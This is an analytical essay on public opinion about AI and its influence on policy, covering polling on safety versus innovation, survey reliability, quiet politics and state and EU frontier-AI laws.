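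Neither US party has a clear advantage on AI. In the AP-NORC poll that Labow reports, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither could do a good job. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that Republicans had a small lead in a September New York Times/Siena poll. Navigator Research found a small Democratic lead in October. These opposite results are roughly what one would expect if voters associated the issue with neither party. GZERO Media also noted before the election that Democrats had yet to agree on a coherent AI strategy.

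But Republicans and Democrats have begun to diverge on AI. In June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about it, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. A year later, Roser reports, the shares were 49% and 56%. The gap is wider on extreme risks. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* finds that the share of liberals concerned about this outcome rose from 42% to 61% between 2023 and September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If party conflict raises salience, AI should soon start to move up the public's list of important issues, particularly among Democrats.

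However, an issue may not need to divide the parties to rank first. Almost everyone agrees that inflation is bad, and it still ranks first because voters can punish whoever is in office. Voters could blame the president over AI too, since Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% disapprove of how President Trump is handling it. But less than a quarter of adults trust the Democrats more, so many who disapprove have no obvious party to turn to.

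### Distant and unlikely harms

Economists usually assume that people give less weight to a harm the further off it is. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a harm 20 years away counts for about 38% as much as the same harm today (1/1.05²⁰). Unlikely harms also count for less, in proportion to their probability.

Discounting the future might explain why someone who sees a tiny chance of disaster in 2060 pays it little attention, but not why people who call extinction likely rank it below health care. Even discounted to 38% of its full weight, everyone's death is an enormous loss. Either these people discount the future very steeply or, more plausibly, they don't calculate this way when a pollster asks about their priorities.

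Some people who say they worry about AI may not hold that view firmly. In the older YouGov poll, 44% of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 70% said the same of nuclear weapons and 25% of an alien invasion. A quarter of the country probably doesn't give serious thought to alien invasion, and some of the 44% may be no more committed to their answer. People also spread their fears over several possible disasters. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), respondents could choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic.

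None of this tests discounting directly. A direct test would require polling the same people on when they expect AI to do harm, how sure they are, and where they rank AI among other issues.

### How attention rises and fades

An issue can move up the public's list of priorities quickly after what political scientists call a focusing event, a sudden, harmful event that the public and policymakers learn about at the same time, such as a large oil spill or a nuclear accident. Jain compares AI to abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but in his account they didn't reveal how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned the ruling in 2022. Yank-Jacobs fears that AI will move up only after a crisis.

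Attention can also fade while the problem remains. Downs called this pattern the issue-attention cycle in 1972 and divided it into five stages. First, experts know about a problem that the public ignores. Then a dramatic event alarms the public and makes it eager for a solution. People gradually realize how much a solution would cost, and to whom. Many become discouraged or bored, and finally another issue takes over. Downs thought this most likely where a minority suffers from the problem and a majority, or a powerful minority, benefits from whatever causes it. AI fits that description reasonably well for now, because many people find it useful.

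September 2026 offers a partial test. That month's news included the laboratory heads' warnings and the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, who warned that AI could cause human extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from September 18 to 21, reported a marked increase in worry.

Other polls show little or no lasting change. The share who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% in September. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share saying AI was advancing too fast at 63% in February, almost the same as AP-NORC's 64% in late September. But 16% of Pew's respondents were "not sure", while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave a definite answer. Among people with a definite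 answer, the share saying "too fast" was higher in February, at about 75%. These figures don't suggest a jump, though they can't prove a fall because the pollsters and wordings differed.

Navigator Research's polls suggest that AI's image may have recovered quickly. In September, 42% of respondents viewed AI favorably and 51% unfavorably. By October 1 to 5, 46% viewed it favorably and 45% unfavorably. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, chance alone could explain the four-point rise in favorable views, though it would less easily explain the six-point drop in unfavorable ones. Two polls a month apart are too few to establish that the public was passing through Downs's cycle.

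The warnings were perhaps a poor candidate for a focusing event because they were about what might happen, and nobody lost a job or a relative because of them. An accident or a wave of layoffs would make AI obtrusive, in Zucker's sense, for the people it hit. Downs also observed that agencies and programs set up at the height of public interest often outlast it, so even a brief surge of attention to AI could have lasting effects if a legislature acted before interest faded.

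## Do the public's views on AI policy amount to a mandate?

Polls on AI show large majorities for some positions. *Trump and AI* (2026) polled 1,007 likely US voters on September 15 and 16, and 76% said they put safety first when it comes to AI, while 12% said innovation. But a mandate is an instruction from voters to the people who govern them, and it is useful only if voters would still stand by it after the interview and officials can tell what it requires. Most people give AI policy little thought, so some of the 76% may have formed their view when they heard the question.

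### Safety or innovation in seven countries

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people to choose between different ways of regulating AI. They surveyed at least 2,000 adults in each of seven countries in December 2025, with quotas for age, gender and education.

The researchers first asked people how far they agreed that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 5.28. They then ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary independently and at random, so that researchers can measure how much each feature affects the choice. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms wrote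 them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally.

People were 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety instead of innovation. Government authorship and international scope each added only 2.9 points. The table gives the results by country. A minus sign means people were less likely to choose a proposal with that feature, and an asterisk marks effects too small to distinguish from chance.

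| Country | Support for regulation (1–7) | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 5.30 | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 5.40 | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
| South Africa | 5.07 | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 5.28 | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 4.77 | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| China | 5.59 | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |
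| All seven | 5.28 | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

These effects make the majorities look smaller than they were. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so nobody could express a preference between safety and innovation. If *p* is the share who chose safety in the other 57%, then

$$0.57\,(2p-1)=0.125,\qquad p\approx 0.61$$

Roughly 61% chose safety when they had the choice. The same calculation gives about 65% in the United States and 70% in the United Kingdom. For government over firms, it gives only 52% or 53% across all countries.

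The preference for safety is therefore much better established than the other two. Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by firms, and in India and South Africa neither side had a clear lead. People in five countries favored international rules, but Americans had no clear preference and the Chinese preferred national ones. This is a serious gap for frontier AI because most leading models come from the United States and China.

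Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that current policy is out of line with what citizens want, above all in the United States, where it resembles the least popular combination, national self-regulation by firms to promote innovation. But judging by their figures, people would choose even this combination about 41% of the time, compared with 59% for the most popular one. On the seven-point scale, the two are only about 0.35 points apart, and the least popular still averages about 4.5, above the neutral midpoint of 4. If the public mildly supports every option, it is hard to say that any of them defies its wishes. The experiment also did not cover the training or release of frontier models, so applying its results to those decisions requires a further inference.

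### Support for a pause

Most Americans support a pause in AI development when pollsters ask about one. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a survey of 1,509 US adults from July 30 to August 4, 2025. Verasight described "a temporary pause on developing AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks", to last "until stronger regulations are in place", attributed the idea to "some experts", and asked, "Do you support or oppose this idea?" Of the respondents, 67% supported the pause, 16% opposed it and 17% were not sure; 36% of all respondents supported it strongly.

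In September 2026, however, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and a pause would stop it temporarily.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) helps to reconcile these findings. In June 2026 the research group asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. One option, close to a pause, was to ban systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Voters preferred this ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. They preferred standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%.

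An advocate could truthfully report that 63% of voters want a ban, and an opponent could truthfully report that 21% do. The three results are still consistent, because voters as a group rank standards first, the ban second and no regulation last. Someone with this ranking would support a pause if they thought the only alternative was carrying on as before, and many people may have understood Verasight's question that way. The 67% is therefore better evidence that people want stronger rules than that they want development to stop.

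### Answers without settled views

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960 to find out how many held real opinions on policy. When asked whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, only about 65% took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered by tossing a coin.

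Converse concluded that many people had no settled view and answered more or less at random. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes. His evidence was that answers four years apart differed no more than answers two years apart, whereas they should have differed more if people had been changing their minds.

A simple version of Converse's model divides people into a share *f* who always give the same answer and a remainder who choose at random between two options. The share *r* who answer the same way twice is then

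$$r=f+\frac{1-f}{2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad f=2r-1$$

With *r* at 0.65, *f* is 0.30, so only about three people in ten had a real opinion on power and housing. The 61% who chose safety in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment could also include many people without a real opinion. Everyone might lean slightly towards safety, or 22% might always choose it while the other 78% choose at random. The poll result would be the same, but in the second case far fewer people would hold a politician to prioritising safety.

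John Zaller offered a different explanation of unstable answers in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In Zaller's account, people pick up arguments and impressions from the news and from conversation, reject some that conflict with their values, and keep the rest without reconciling them. They then answer survey questions using whichever of these come to mind first.

Imagine someone who has picked up ten considerations about AI, six of which favor strict rules. Three come to mind at random, and the person goes with the majority of the three. The chance of an answer in favor of strict rules is

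$$\frac{\binom{6}{2}\binom{4}{1}+\binom{6}{3}}{\binom{10}{3}}=\frac{80}{120}=\frac{2}{3}$$

Someone who favours strict rules two times in three has a (2/3)² + (1/3)², or about 56%, chance of giving the same answer in two separate interviews. This person would look almost like one of Converse's coin-tossers, who answer at random, but does lean towards strict rules. In practice, the two differ because a news story, an advertisement or an earlier question can change this person's answer by changing what comes to mind.

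### Testing opinions on AI

*The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, a 2026 study, used a test fairly close to Converse's. US adults chose between values for AI, such as safety and honesty, in ten pairs, each shown twice with the order reversed. The 1,649 people in the final sample made the same choice both times in 79% of cases. Under the coin-toss model, that implies a firm preference in about 59% of cases, roughly twice Converse's figure for power and housing.

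The comparison makes opinions on AI look more stable than they are, because people answered the whole set of questions in about 14 minutes and could remember their earlier answers, whereas Converse's respondents had two years to forget theirs. But the inconsistent answers don't look careless. People took nine seconds longer over the pairings on which they switched, as one would expect if they found it hard to choose between the two values. This fits Zaller's account, in which people have mixed feelings, better than Converse's, in which they have no opinion.

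Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment provides another test, because it varied which of the three subjects people saw first. The preference for government over firms was 4.0 points stronger in the second set of choices than in the first, and 2.9 points stronger in the third than in the first. Since the overall effect was 2.9 points, it must have been only about half a point in the first set. People apparently had almost no view on who should write the rules until they had compared several proposals. The preference for safety did not change significantly with the order.

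People also chose whichever proposal came first 56% of the time. The researchers balanced the order, so this does not distort their averages, but order affected choices more than whether governments or firms would write the rules. In addition, 39% of the sample failed a demanding attention check. Those who passed had slightly stronger preferences, which suggests that inattentive people added noise but did not create the majority for safety.

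Arguments can also change opinion on AI. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a study of 2,142 Americans, some of whom saw messages about AI's environmental benefits. Those messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidizing the adoption of AI-enabled technology. Zaller's account predicts this, although an effect measured straight after a message may not last.

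### Easy agreement and missing costs

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out. This tendency, called agreement bias, can inflate support for almost anything. The AI Policy Institute's highest figures came from asking people whether they agreed with a statement: 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82% that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. In the survey's other question formats, support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78%. Agreement bias may explain some of the difference, but so may the content of the statements, since an off switch sounds harmless. Lundgren and Tallberg's general question about regulation is also open to agreement bias, but their conjoint experiment avoids it because people had to choose between two proposals.

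A question can also inflate support by omitting tradeoffs. *Trump and AI* asked voters whether they prioritized safety or innovation, without mentioning the downsides of either. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a question that gave a reason for each side. In response, 59% favored strict regulation because of AI's risks and 25% favored minimal regulation to promote innovation. Caution led by 34 points, compared with 64 in *Trump and AI*, though the two polls also differed in their samples and questions.

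Majority support for stricter AI rules can persist even when a survey question presents a larger tradeoff. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most US voters in an April 2026 survey preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead in AI as a result. This is stronger evidence of support than answers to a question that mentions no tradeoff, although losing the lead to China is an abstract loss for most people. A question about higher taxes or a delayed medical treatment would be a harder test of their support.

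Critics of AI polls can overstate such problems, as a dispute over Blue Rose Research's slide deck illustrates. In March 2026, Blue Rose asked 6,594 people which of two priorities the government should put first. One was helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limited technology companies' profits. The other was giving those companies incentives to innovate so that America outcompetes the world, even if they profited while eliminating American jobs. Respondents chose helping workers by 58% to 20%, with 22% unsure.

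The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank, replied in *Polling as Propaganda* that the deck was a Democratic messaging document. It argued that the question presents a false choice, because technology that raises productivity also tends to raise living standards. It also accused Blue Rose of priming people with talk of a "rigged" economy, playing down the finding that 44% were optimistic about AI and 41% pessimistic, and testing an advertisement that baselessly claimed AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years.

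ITIF is right about the purpose of the deck, which ends with measurements of how much different videos increase support for Democrats. Its complaint about the question also has some merit. Both options mention a downside, but one is for technology companies and the other is for workers, and most respondents are more likely to sympathize with workers. The question would have been fairer if helping workers had come with a cost to the respondent, such as higher taxes.

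ITIF's other objections are weaker. It quotes the innovation option without its most attractive part, the promise that America would outcompete the world. Blue Rose asked about a rigged economy in a separate survey three months earlier, so that question could hardly have primed the answers about workers. Blue Rose also did not hide the 44% to 41% split, which appears on the same slide as the finding that 69% expected AI more intelligent than humans to be mostly harmful. The slide also shows a second question about optimism, on AI's long-term impact on society, which 18% answered with "optimistic" and 39% with "pessimistic". ITIF treats the 44% to 41% split as the true state of opinion, but gives no reason to prefer it to the second result.

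The best support for Blue Rose's finding is a similar result from pollsters with no stake in Democratic messaging. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten adults in AP-NORC's September poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to protect workers, while about half said so of promoting innovation. Trump voters in Blue Rose's survey also chose workers, by 50% to 24%. It is reasonable to believe that most Americans put workers ahead of technology companies, but the 58% figure comes from one question.

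ITIF's own polling needs the same care. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 67% of adults thought technology companies had a responsibility to limit the use of their products even when the government disagrees. The appeal of the word "responsibility" may have raised that figure, and only 53% thought companies should have the right to keep their AI out of uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

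### Why unsure individuals can still make an informative majority

Christopher Achen disputed Converse's conclusion in 1975, arguing that much of the instability in answers came from vague questions, which people with steady views could reasonably answer differently on different days. Even if many people do answer at random, their answers split roughly evenly in a large sample, so the side with the majority is the one that people with real views prefer.

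This defense fails if the errors all point the same way. A leading question biases answers in the same direction, and a larger sample doesn't correct this. The best check is to vary the wording and the pollster. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support exceeded opposition by at least 5 to 2 each time. Rutgers and Change Research, using their own wording, also found majorities for stricter rules. The preference for safety was also clear in five of the seven countries Lundgren and Tallberg studied, and it was about as strong among people who failed a short quiz on AI as among those who passed.

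Republicans' views on AI seem fairly independent of their views of President Trump, who has opposed slowing AI down. In Zaller's account, people who follow politics tend to adopt the views of leaders they trust, so Republicans should have moved towards his position. Yet Labow reports that 54% of Republicans said in September that AI was developing too fast, compared with 76% of Democrats. In *Trump and AI*, Republicans preferred safety to innovation by 73% to 18%, even though more of them thought Trump prioritized innovation (42%) than safety (28%).

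The majority now includes both parties, but that may not last. In the same poll, 40% of Republicans approved of Trump's handling of AI, 18% disapproved, and 42% were unsure. Many of them may not have noticed the disagreement, or may not mind it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center commented on one of its surveys that "the public is waiting to see what politicians will do". If so, a long partisan fight over AI could still split the majority.

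Politicians have to think about future opinion as well as today's. In *Public Opinion and American Democracy* (1961), the political scientist V. O. Key used the term "latent opinion" for the view that the public would probably form and act on if an issue became prominent. An official who relaxes safety rules while the public is paying little attention should ask how voters would judge that decision after an accident, when an opponent is running advertisements about it. On this view, today's weakly held survey answers matter only as a clue to which way people would move once they paid attention.

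If AI became more prominent, the public would probably want more caution. Lundgren and Tallberg found the strongest preference for safety among people who considered AI risky or expected it to harm them personally, so an event that made more people feel this way should increase support for strict rules. They compare AI to nuclear power, where opinion on regulation has responded sharply to accidents. But this forecast depends on what kind of event makes AI prominent. If an AI system found a cure for a common cancer and a regulator delayed the cure, more people might support looser rules.

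### What legislators can and cannot learn from the polls

The evidence is good enough to guide the broad direction of policy in the United States, Britain and Germany. Most people there want governments to put safety ahead of faster innovation, and American voters prefer binding requirements to voluntary ones. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 65% preferred required government review of the most capable models, while 22% preferred voluntary review. Only 16% of voters wanted to bar states from regulating AI, while 50% would let states act until Congress does and 20% would let them act indefinitely. A legislator who voted to remove existing safety rules without replacing them could not plausibly claim to be following the public's wishes.

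Opinion on who should set the rules is less settled. American voters preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24% in the AI Policy Institute's survey, but the lead was only about five points in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, even when the two proposals differed on who would set the standards. Fox News reported in a headline that voters in one of its polls say to go slow on AI but don't know who should steer. Americans also have no firm preference between national and international rules, so the polls are not a mandate for or against a treaty.

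Polls offer almost no guidance on the details of AI policy. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) estimates that about 60% of people very interested in AI, and 93% of those with no interest, were unaware of the EU's rules on it. Among people who considered current regulation too strict, 73% still wanted legal requirements for AI. They may want different or fewer rules, but a majority for "regulation" includes them alongside people who want much stricter laws.

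Even the 86% who want an off switch have not chosen a specific policy. The AI Policy Institute notes that its question did not specify a mechanism, and that researchers apply the idea to licensing the chips that run AI, revoking access to a model, and cutting power to a data center. These measures would give authority to different bodies and impose very different costs.

Voters have thought even less about computing-power thresholds. Under the EU's AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, while California's 2025 law sets its threshold at 10²⁶, ten times as many. If pollsters asked people to choose between the two, most would probably pick one, but a legislature would learn very little from the result. The same is true of questions about how long a safety review should last, what score a model must reach to pass, and whether a developer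 needs a license before training or only before release.

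## Do governments follow public opinion on AI when few voters are watching?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws on frontier AI, although hardly any voters rank AI as their top issue. Polls suggest that most people want such rules. But the California and New York laws require less of developers than earlier versions did, and AI companies had opposed much of what was removed. Research on other issues helps explain how a government can follow the public on the general direction of policy and organized interests on the details.

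### Quiet politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper uses the term "quiet politics" for policymaking on matters that voters ignore. Culpepper argues that business does well under these conditions largely because few other people have a reason to master the subject.

If a voter gives prices a weight of 0.6 and AI a weight of 0.05, a legislator who moves one point closer to that voter on prices reduces the weighted distance between them by 0.6. Moving four points closer on AI reduces it by only 0.2. A legislator who wants to be re-elected therefore has little reason to spend a month learning how developers test their models.

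Governments still have to write rules for AI when few voters are watching, and many of the people who understand the subject work for AI companies. *Quiet Politics and the power of business*, an essay by Glenn Morgan and Christian Ibsen, attributes business influence partly to governments' need for this expertise. According to *Quiet politics* (2011), a summary of Culpepper's book, managers rely mainly on strong lobbying and on the deference of legislators and reporters to what managers know. This influence doesn't require bribes or threats, because an official who has never met anyone able to write an alternative may sincerely believe that a company's draft is the only workable one.

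If the voter's weight on AI rose to 0.3, the same four-point move would be worth 1.2, and the legislator would have good reason to hire an independent expert. Reporters would also start calling the company's critics. Culpepper (2012) sums up the theory in *Business Power and Democratic Politics* by saying that business power goes down as political salience goes up.

Some evidence for this comes from outside AI. American Affairs, a policy journal, describes Mark Smith's study of more than 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position. The Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side, probably because the issues that unite business are often ones that voters notice. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) recounts that Swiss business also lost referendums on immigration and executive pay. Publicity makes business compete for public support,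 but business sometimes wins, as it did in a well-publicized Swiss campaign against an inheritance tax, when it argued that the tax would destroy small and medium-sized firms.

Higher salience may also reduce the industry's advantage less in AI than in most fields. It gives officials a reason to learn, but they cannot study an unreleased model unless its developer gives them access.

### Widening the conflict

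In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued that the outcome of a conflict depends on how many people join it. The side winning a private dispute wants to keep it private, while the losing side has a reason to bring in outsiders who might change the result. A tenant whose landlord won't fix the wiring, for instance, might call a newspaper.

Salience is therefore partly something that people fight over. A safety group that has lost an argument with a company's lobbyists can take it to parents or actors, and the company can respond by warning small businesses about compliance costs. Either side can also move the dispute to another institution. A company that is losing in state legislatures may prefer to fight in Congress, where one law could override all the state laws.

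### How often policy matches opinion

*The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) compared public opinion with policy in the 50 US states on 39 issues in eight areas, including abortion, health care and education. It found that a state's policy matched majority opinion only about half the time. Yet states where more people supported a policy were much more likely to have it.

These findings are compatible. Suppose states usually adopt a policy once support reaches 65%. A state with 70% support will probably have the policy, and one with 55% probably won't. Policy then responds to opinion, even though the majority in the second state doesn't get its way. Salience was among the strongest influences on how often policy and opinion agreed, along with term limits and how professional the legislature was.

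*Democratic deficit on salient issues*, a follow-up on seven health and immigration policies, found that the match between state policy and public opinion improved somewhat over time. States were more likely to bring a policy into line with opinion when the majority was larger. This is mildly encouraging for supporters of AI regulation, who are often in a large majority.

Other evidence casts doubt on whether public attention makes legislators follow opinion more closely. Matsusaka (2025) compared legislators' votes with referendum results on the same laws, which avoids the problems of survey wording. Legislators voted with their district's majority about two-thirds of the time, but media attention was not reliably linked to how often they did so. They seemed mostly to vote according to their own beliefs. If so, voters influence policy more by choosing whom to elect than by watching what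 legislators do in office.

### Whose opinions count

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 proposed changes to US federal policy for *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They used survey questions from 1981 to 2002 to estimate support for each change among people with middle incomes (*M*) and among affluent people at the 90th percentile (*E*). They also measured the balance of interest groups for and against it (*G*), then checked whether the change happened within four years. With each measure scaled from 0 to 1, their estimate of the chance of adoption was

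$$Y=a+0.03M+0.76E+0.56G$$

where *a* is a constant. Middle-income opinion on its own had a coefficient of 0.64, but this fell almost to zero once the model included the other two measures. Ordinary people apparently got what they wanted mainly when affluent people wanted it too.

Critics replied that the two groups' opinions were too similar for the model to separate their influence well. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that the majorities of the two groups agreed with each other on about 90% of the same proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. With that many cases, the margin of error is about seven points, so the result is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Omar Bashir (2015) also noted that the full model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes.

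These criticisms weaken the claim about affluent citizens more than the claim about organized groups, which matters more for AI. In the same data, even when 80% of the public favored a change in federal policy, it happened only about 43% of the time. The lack of a federal AI safety law is therefore weak evidence that companies blocked one, since popular proposals often fail for other reasons.

### The public as thermostat

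Christopher Wlezien's thermostat model describes how opinion and policy might adjust to each other over time. Let *P\** be the amount of regulation the public wants and *P* the amount it has. The public's demand for more is the difference between them:

$$R_t=P^{*}_t-P_t$$

If the public wants 7 units of regulation and has 3, the gap *R* is 4. If the government responds by adding 2 units, *R* falls to 2, and fewer people should tell pollsters they want more regulation. Wlezien found this pattern in American opinion on defense spending, where support for further increases fell after spending went up.

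The model holds only if politicians expect a reward for closing the gap and the public notices when they do. If nobody hears about a new AI law, demand for regulation will stay at 4, and the politicians who passed the law will get no credit.

AI complicates the model because *P\** can rise too, as more capable systems make people want more protection. The share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast was about the same in February 2026 as in September. People may not have noticed the new state laws, or they may have noticed them and thought them inadequate, but the polls don't show which.

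### Congress and state AI laws

A clear example of quiet politics came in May 2025, when the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill of more than 1,000 pages with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia who voted for the bill, later admitted she hadn't known the provision was in it.

Large technology companies and investors favored the moratorium. Then the conflict widened, much as Schattschneider would have predicted. Opponents included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, child-safety campaigners, Anthropic's chief executive, and musicians who wanted to keep Tennessee's law against AI imitations of their voices. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

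The margin of the Senate vote exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium on state AI regulation, because senators who had supported the moratorium joined the majority once it was clearly going to lose. Still, the result matched public opinion, since few voters want to bar states from regulating AI.

Most voters probably never heard of the vote, so it is poor evidence that high salience defeated the industry. Quiet politics favors business most when business is the only organized side, but here state officials had their own powers to defend, and children's advocates and musicians had organizations and lobbyists.

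The moratorium's supporters tried again in November 2025, when Republicans were circulating language to block states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Congress left the language out of that year's defense bill. In December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order cannot itself repeal them.

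A draft bill from June 2026, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and, in exchange, require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer advocates objected too. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

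The freeze had shrunk from ten years in the 2025 proposal to three, and the leading companies would have had to accept audits in return. Public and organized opposition probably meant that overriding the states required more concessions, although the two proposals had different sponsors. Bullis (2026) noted in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers by mid-September. McDaniel (2026) found in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI development, but expected that passing a law might take a while.

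### California and New York

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have made developers of the most expensive models prepare safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. Google, Meta, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress. Elon Musk and more than 100 Hollywood figures supported it, and Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

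Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security. He also noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. This is an example of what political scientists call structural power, where a government may avoid offending an industry because it depends on the industry's investment, whether or not anyone lobbies. Culpepper describes similar bargains in Ireland, where governments of different parties protected the tax policies that attracted American technology firms.

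SB 1047 drew far more press coverage than most state bills, but coverage is a poor guide to whether voters would punish Newsom for vetoing it. He could not run for governor again, and when he vetoed the bill, a presidential election was five weeks away. Polls differ on whether the veto went against majority opinion. Surveys by the bill's supporters found large majorities in favor, while a survey for the state Chamber of Commerce that described the bill in hostile terms found 28% in favor and 46% against.

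Newsom then asked academics and policy experts for advice, which gave the state expertise from outside the companies. Their report, published in June 2025, emphasized transparency, and Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, in September. Anthropic endorsed it. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that industry lobbying weakened the law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, describes how late amendments reduced the number of people protected for reporting dangers. The final text covers employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who notices a problem during other work may not be protected.

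New York followed a similar course. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with a state senate vote of 58 to 1. Technology companies and investors lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

| Bill | Main duties | Highest penalties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Safety plan, shutdown capability, outside audits, no release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% | Vetoed in September 2024 |
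| California SB 53 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protections | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Safety plan, incident reports within 72 hours, no release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | $10 million, then $30 million | Amended before taking effect |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

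The most important provision removed was the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Both surviving laws require companies to describe their safety practices and report failures, but let developers decide whether to release a model. Some of these changes can reasonably be defended, since "unreasonable risk" is hard to define for a technology this new, and matching rules in two large states are easier to comply with. But fines of $1 million are trivial for companies of this size.

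Illinois has since joined them. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, finds that all three states' laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Most voters want mandatory government review of the most capable models. The laws move in that direction but don't go that far.

Decisions about how to carry out a law also matter, and they attract even less attention than the bills did. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state. Few voters will follow what counts as a reportable incident or how thoroughly officials read the companies' reports.

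### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is an example of successful regulation under low salience, but also of lobbying. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, when few Europeans were likely to be demanding it. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings that senior Commission officials held on AI in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academic researchers.

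In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for the most general models with codes of conduct. The French developer Mistral, which had a former French digital minister as a co-founder and adviser, was among the companies arguing for lighter rules. The final law still included binding duties for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most capable, and the European Parliament approved it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. Industry had an overwhelming share of the meetings but evidently did not control the outcome.

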